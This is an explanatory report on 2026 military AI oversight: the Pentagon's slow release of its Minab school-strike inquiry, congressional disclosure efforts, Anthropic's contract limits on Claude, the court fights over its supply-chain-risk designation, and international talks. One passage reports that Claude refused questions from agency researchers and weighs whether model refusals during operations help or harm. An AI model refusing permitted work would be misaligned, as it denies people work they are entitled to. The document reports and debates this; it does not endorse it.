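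More than two dozen senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wrote again on 13 July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the senators wanted the findings within a week, an unclassified version for the public, and a plan listing specific corrections. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base.

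The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a later CNN report that, by early July, the military had not ordered one of its usual reviews. In that review, which normally follows the first two stages of a damage assessment, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts study all the available intelligence about a notable strike. CNN also reported that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews from the separate inquiry, so few officers could read them while US commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

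CNN's sources gave two explanations. One said the agency's review could not run alongside the independent inquiry, which the military had assigned to a general from outside Central Command. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when an assessment by the same agency undercut President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. The agency had also reportedly supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work, which was a good reason to bring in an outsider. These reasons do not explain why officers planning new strikes could not see a summary of the lessons.

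The general's findings reached Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that investigators then needed to trace mistakes going back years. By September the report had been all but complete for several months, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties. In mid-October The Straits Times reported the plan to wait until after the elections to release the report, though officials had still not settled the timing. On 20 October a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. He answered that there was "still an investigation ongoing, and when it's time to release it, we will" (transcribed by Rupar, 2026).

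Both chambers put disclosure clauses into their drafts of the annual defence bill for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version includes a clause by Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of this report and other civilian-harm investigations.

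Under the House clause, the 30 days begin when the Pentagon completes the report, so the department could delay the deadline for as long as it calls the investigation unfinished. The clause also sends the report to a committee, which may be unable to publish classified parts. A fixed date and an unclassified summary would solve both problems. Congress can also attach a penalty, as it did in its previous defence bill, which withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over video of strikes on boats it said were carrying drugs.

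The bill's final text was not public on 3 December, so it was uncertain whether either disclosure clause would survive. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate majority leader John Thune was still negotiating and said the text might come out that weekend. One dispute was whether the bill should cut off funding for the war with Iran.

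Lawmakers have also tried to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth. The resolution cited the cuts made to the civilian-harm office before the school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which the minority cannot do alone.

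Publication of the Minab report may not answer the main questions. Another inquiry from the same war covered an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. AP obtained the report on 2 December, and The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes nearly 400 heavily redacted pages, more than 50 of them blank. The readable parts recommend no discipline, contain little about how to prevent another such attack, and conflict with some soldiers' sworn statements. The Army gave that report to the soldiers' families. A similarly redacted Minab report could omit what Congress asked about, since the Pentagon may treat Maven's role as classified.

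### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

A company can also restrict a military use through its contract, as Anthropic tried to do with its two limits on Claude. Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" wording, which Hegseth had ordered in a January strategy memo for all the department's AI contracts.

Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes the company's reasons, which were that today's leading models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights.

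Neither restriction would have prevented Claude from being used for the Minab target list. The weapons restriction covered fully autonomous systems, and Maven requires a person to select each target. Anthropic's limits therefore left the same gap as Directive 3000.09. A company worried about hurried reviews would need different terms, such as a requirement that every summary show the dates of its sources. It would also need a way to check compliance on classified networks, where it may see little of how its model is used.

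Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed the formal determination on 3 March. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
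| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two judges to one |

The California judge called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless" and found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

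The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority accepted this as a real risk even if Anthropic had no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law, like the other law, required malice.

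Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority still relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. That reasoning could apply to any supplier of a language model. The firm also notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases, because either designation can keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

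Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider in October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and called this a sign that the reasons came afterwards. They also warned that developers would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban. The challenge was still pending in mid-November.

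The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier able to veto an operation answers to neither the voters who choose the government nor the Congress that writes the laws. A model that refuses a task during a battle could also endanger troops. But a model that never refuses is not necessarily accurate, and a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, while a user who gets a confident false summary has no such warning.

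Anthropic's best argument is that a developer can measure its model's failures before a commander has seen any. The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves all limits to the law, which has few rules on recommended targets. Still, the events of 2026 suggest that one company's refusal is a weak control. Anthropic's refusal changed Maven's supplier, but there is no sign that it changed how people review targets. Rules on review would have to come from Congress or the Pentagon to apply to every supplier.

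### International talks on military AI

Governments agreed on no binding rule for decision-support software in 2025, and the main agreement of early 2026 was voluntary. Ministers and officials met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign.

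The UN's longest-running talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons. A group of government experts holds them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A system that passes its suggestions to an officer falls outside both this description and the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The General Assembly has discussed military AI more broadly since 2024, and the Secretary-General collected governments' views in a 2025 report, but neither created obligations.

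The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. The declaration expressly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls for auditable methods and data sources, and for training that reduces automation bias. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors. To show that it is following the declaration, a government could publish how many planted errors its targeting staff catch and whether its interface saves the prompts and replies behind each approved target.
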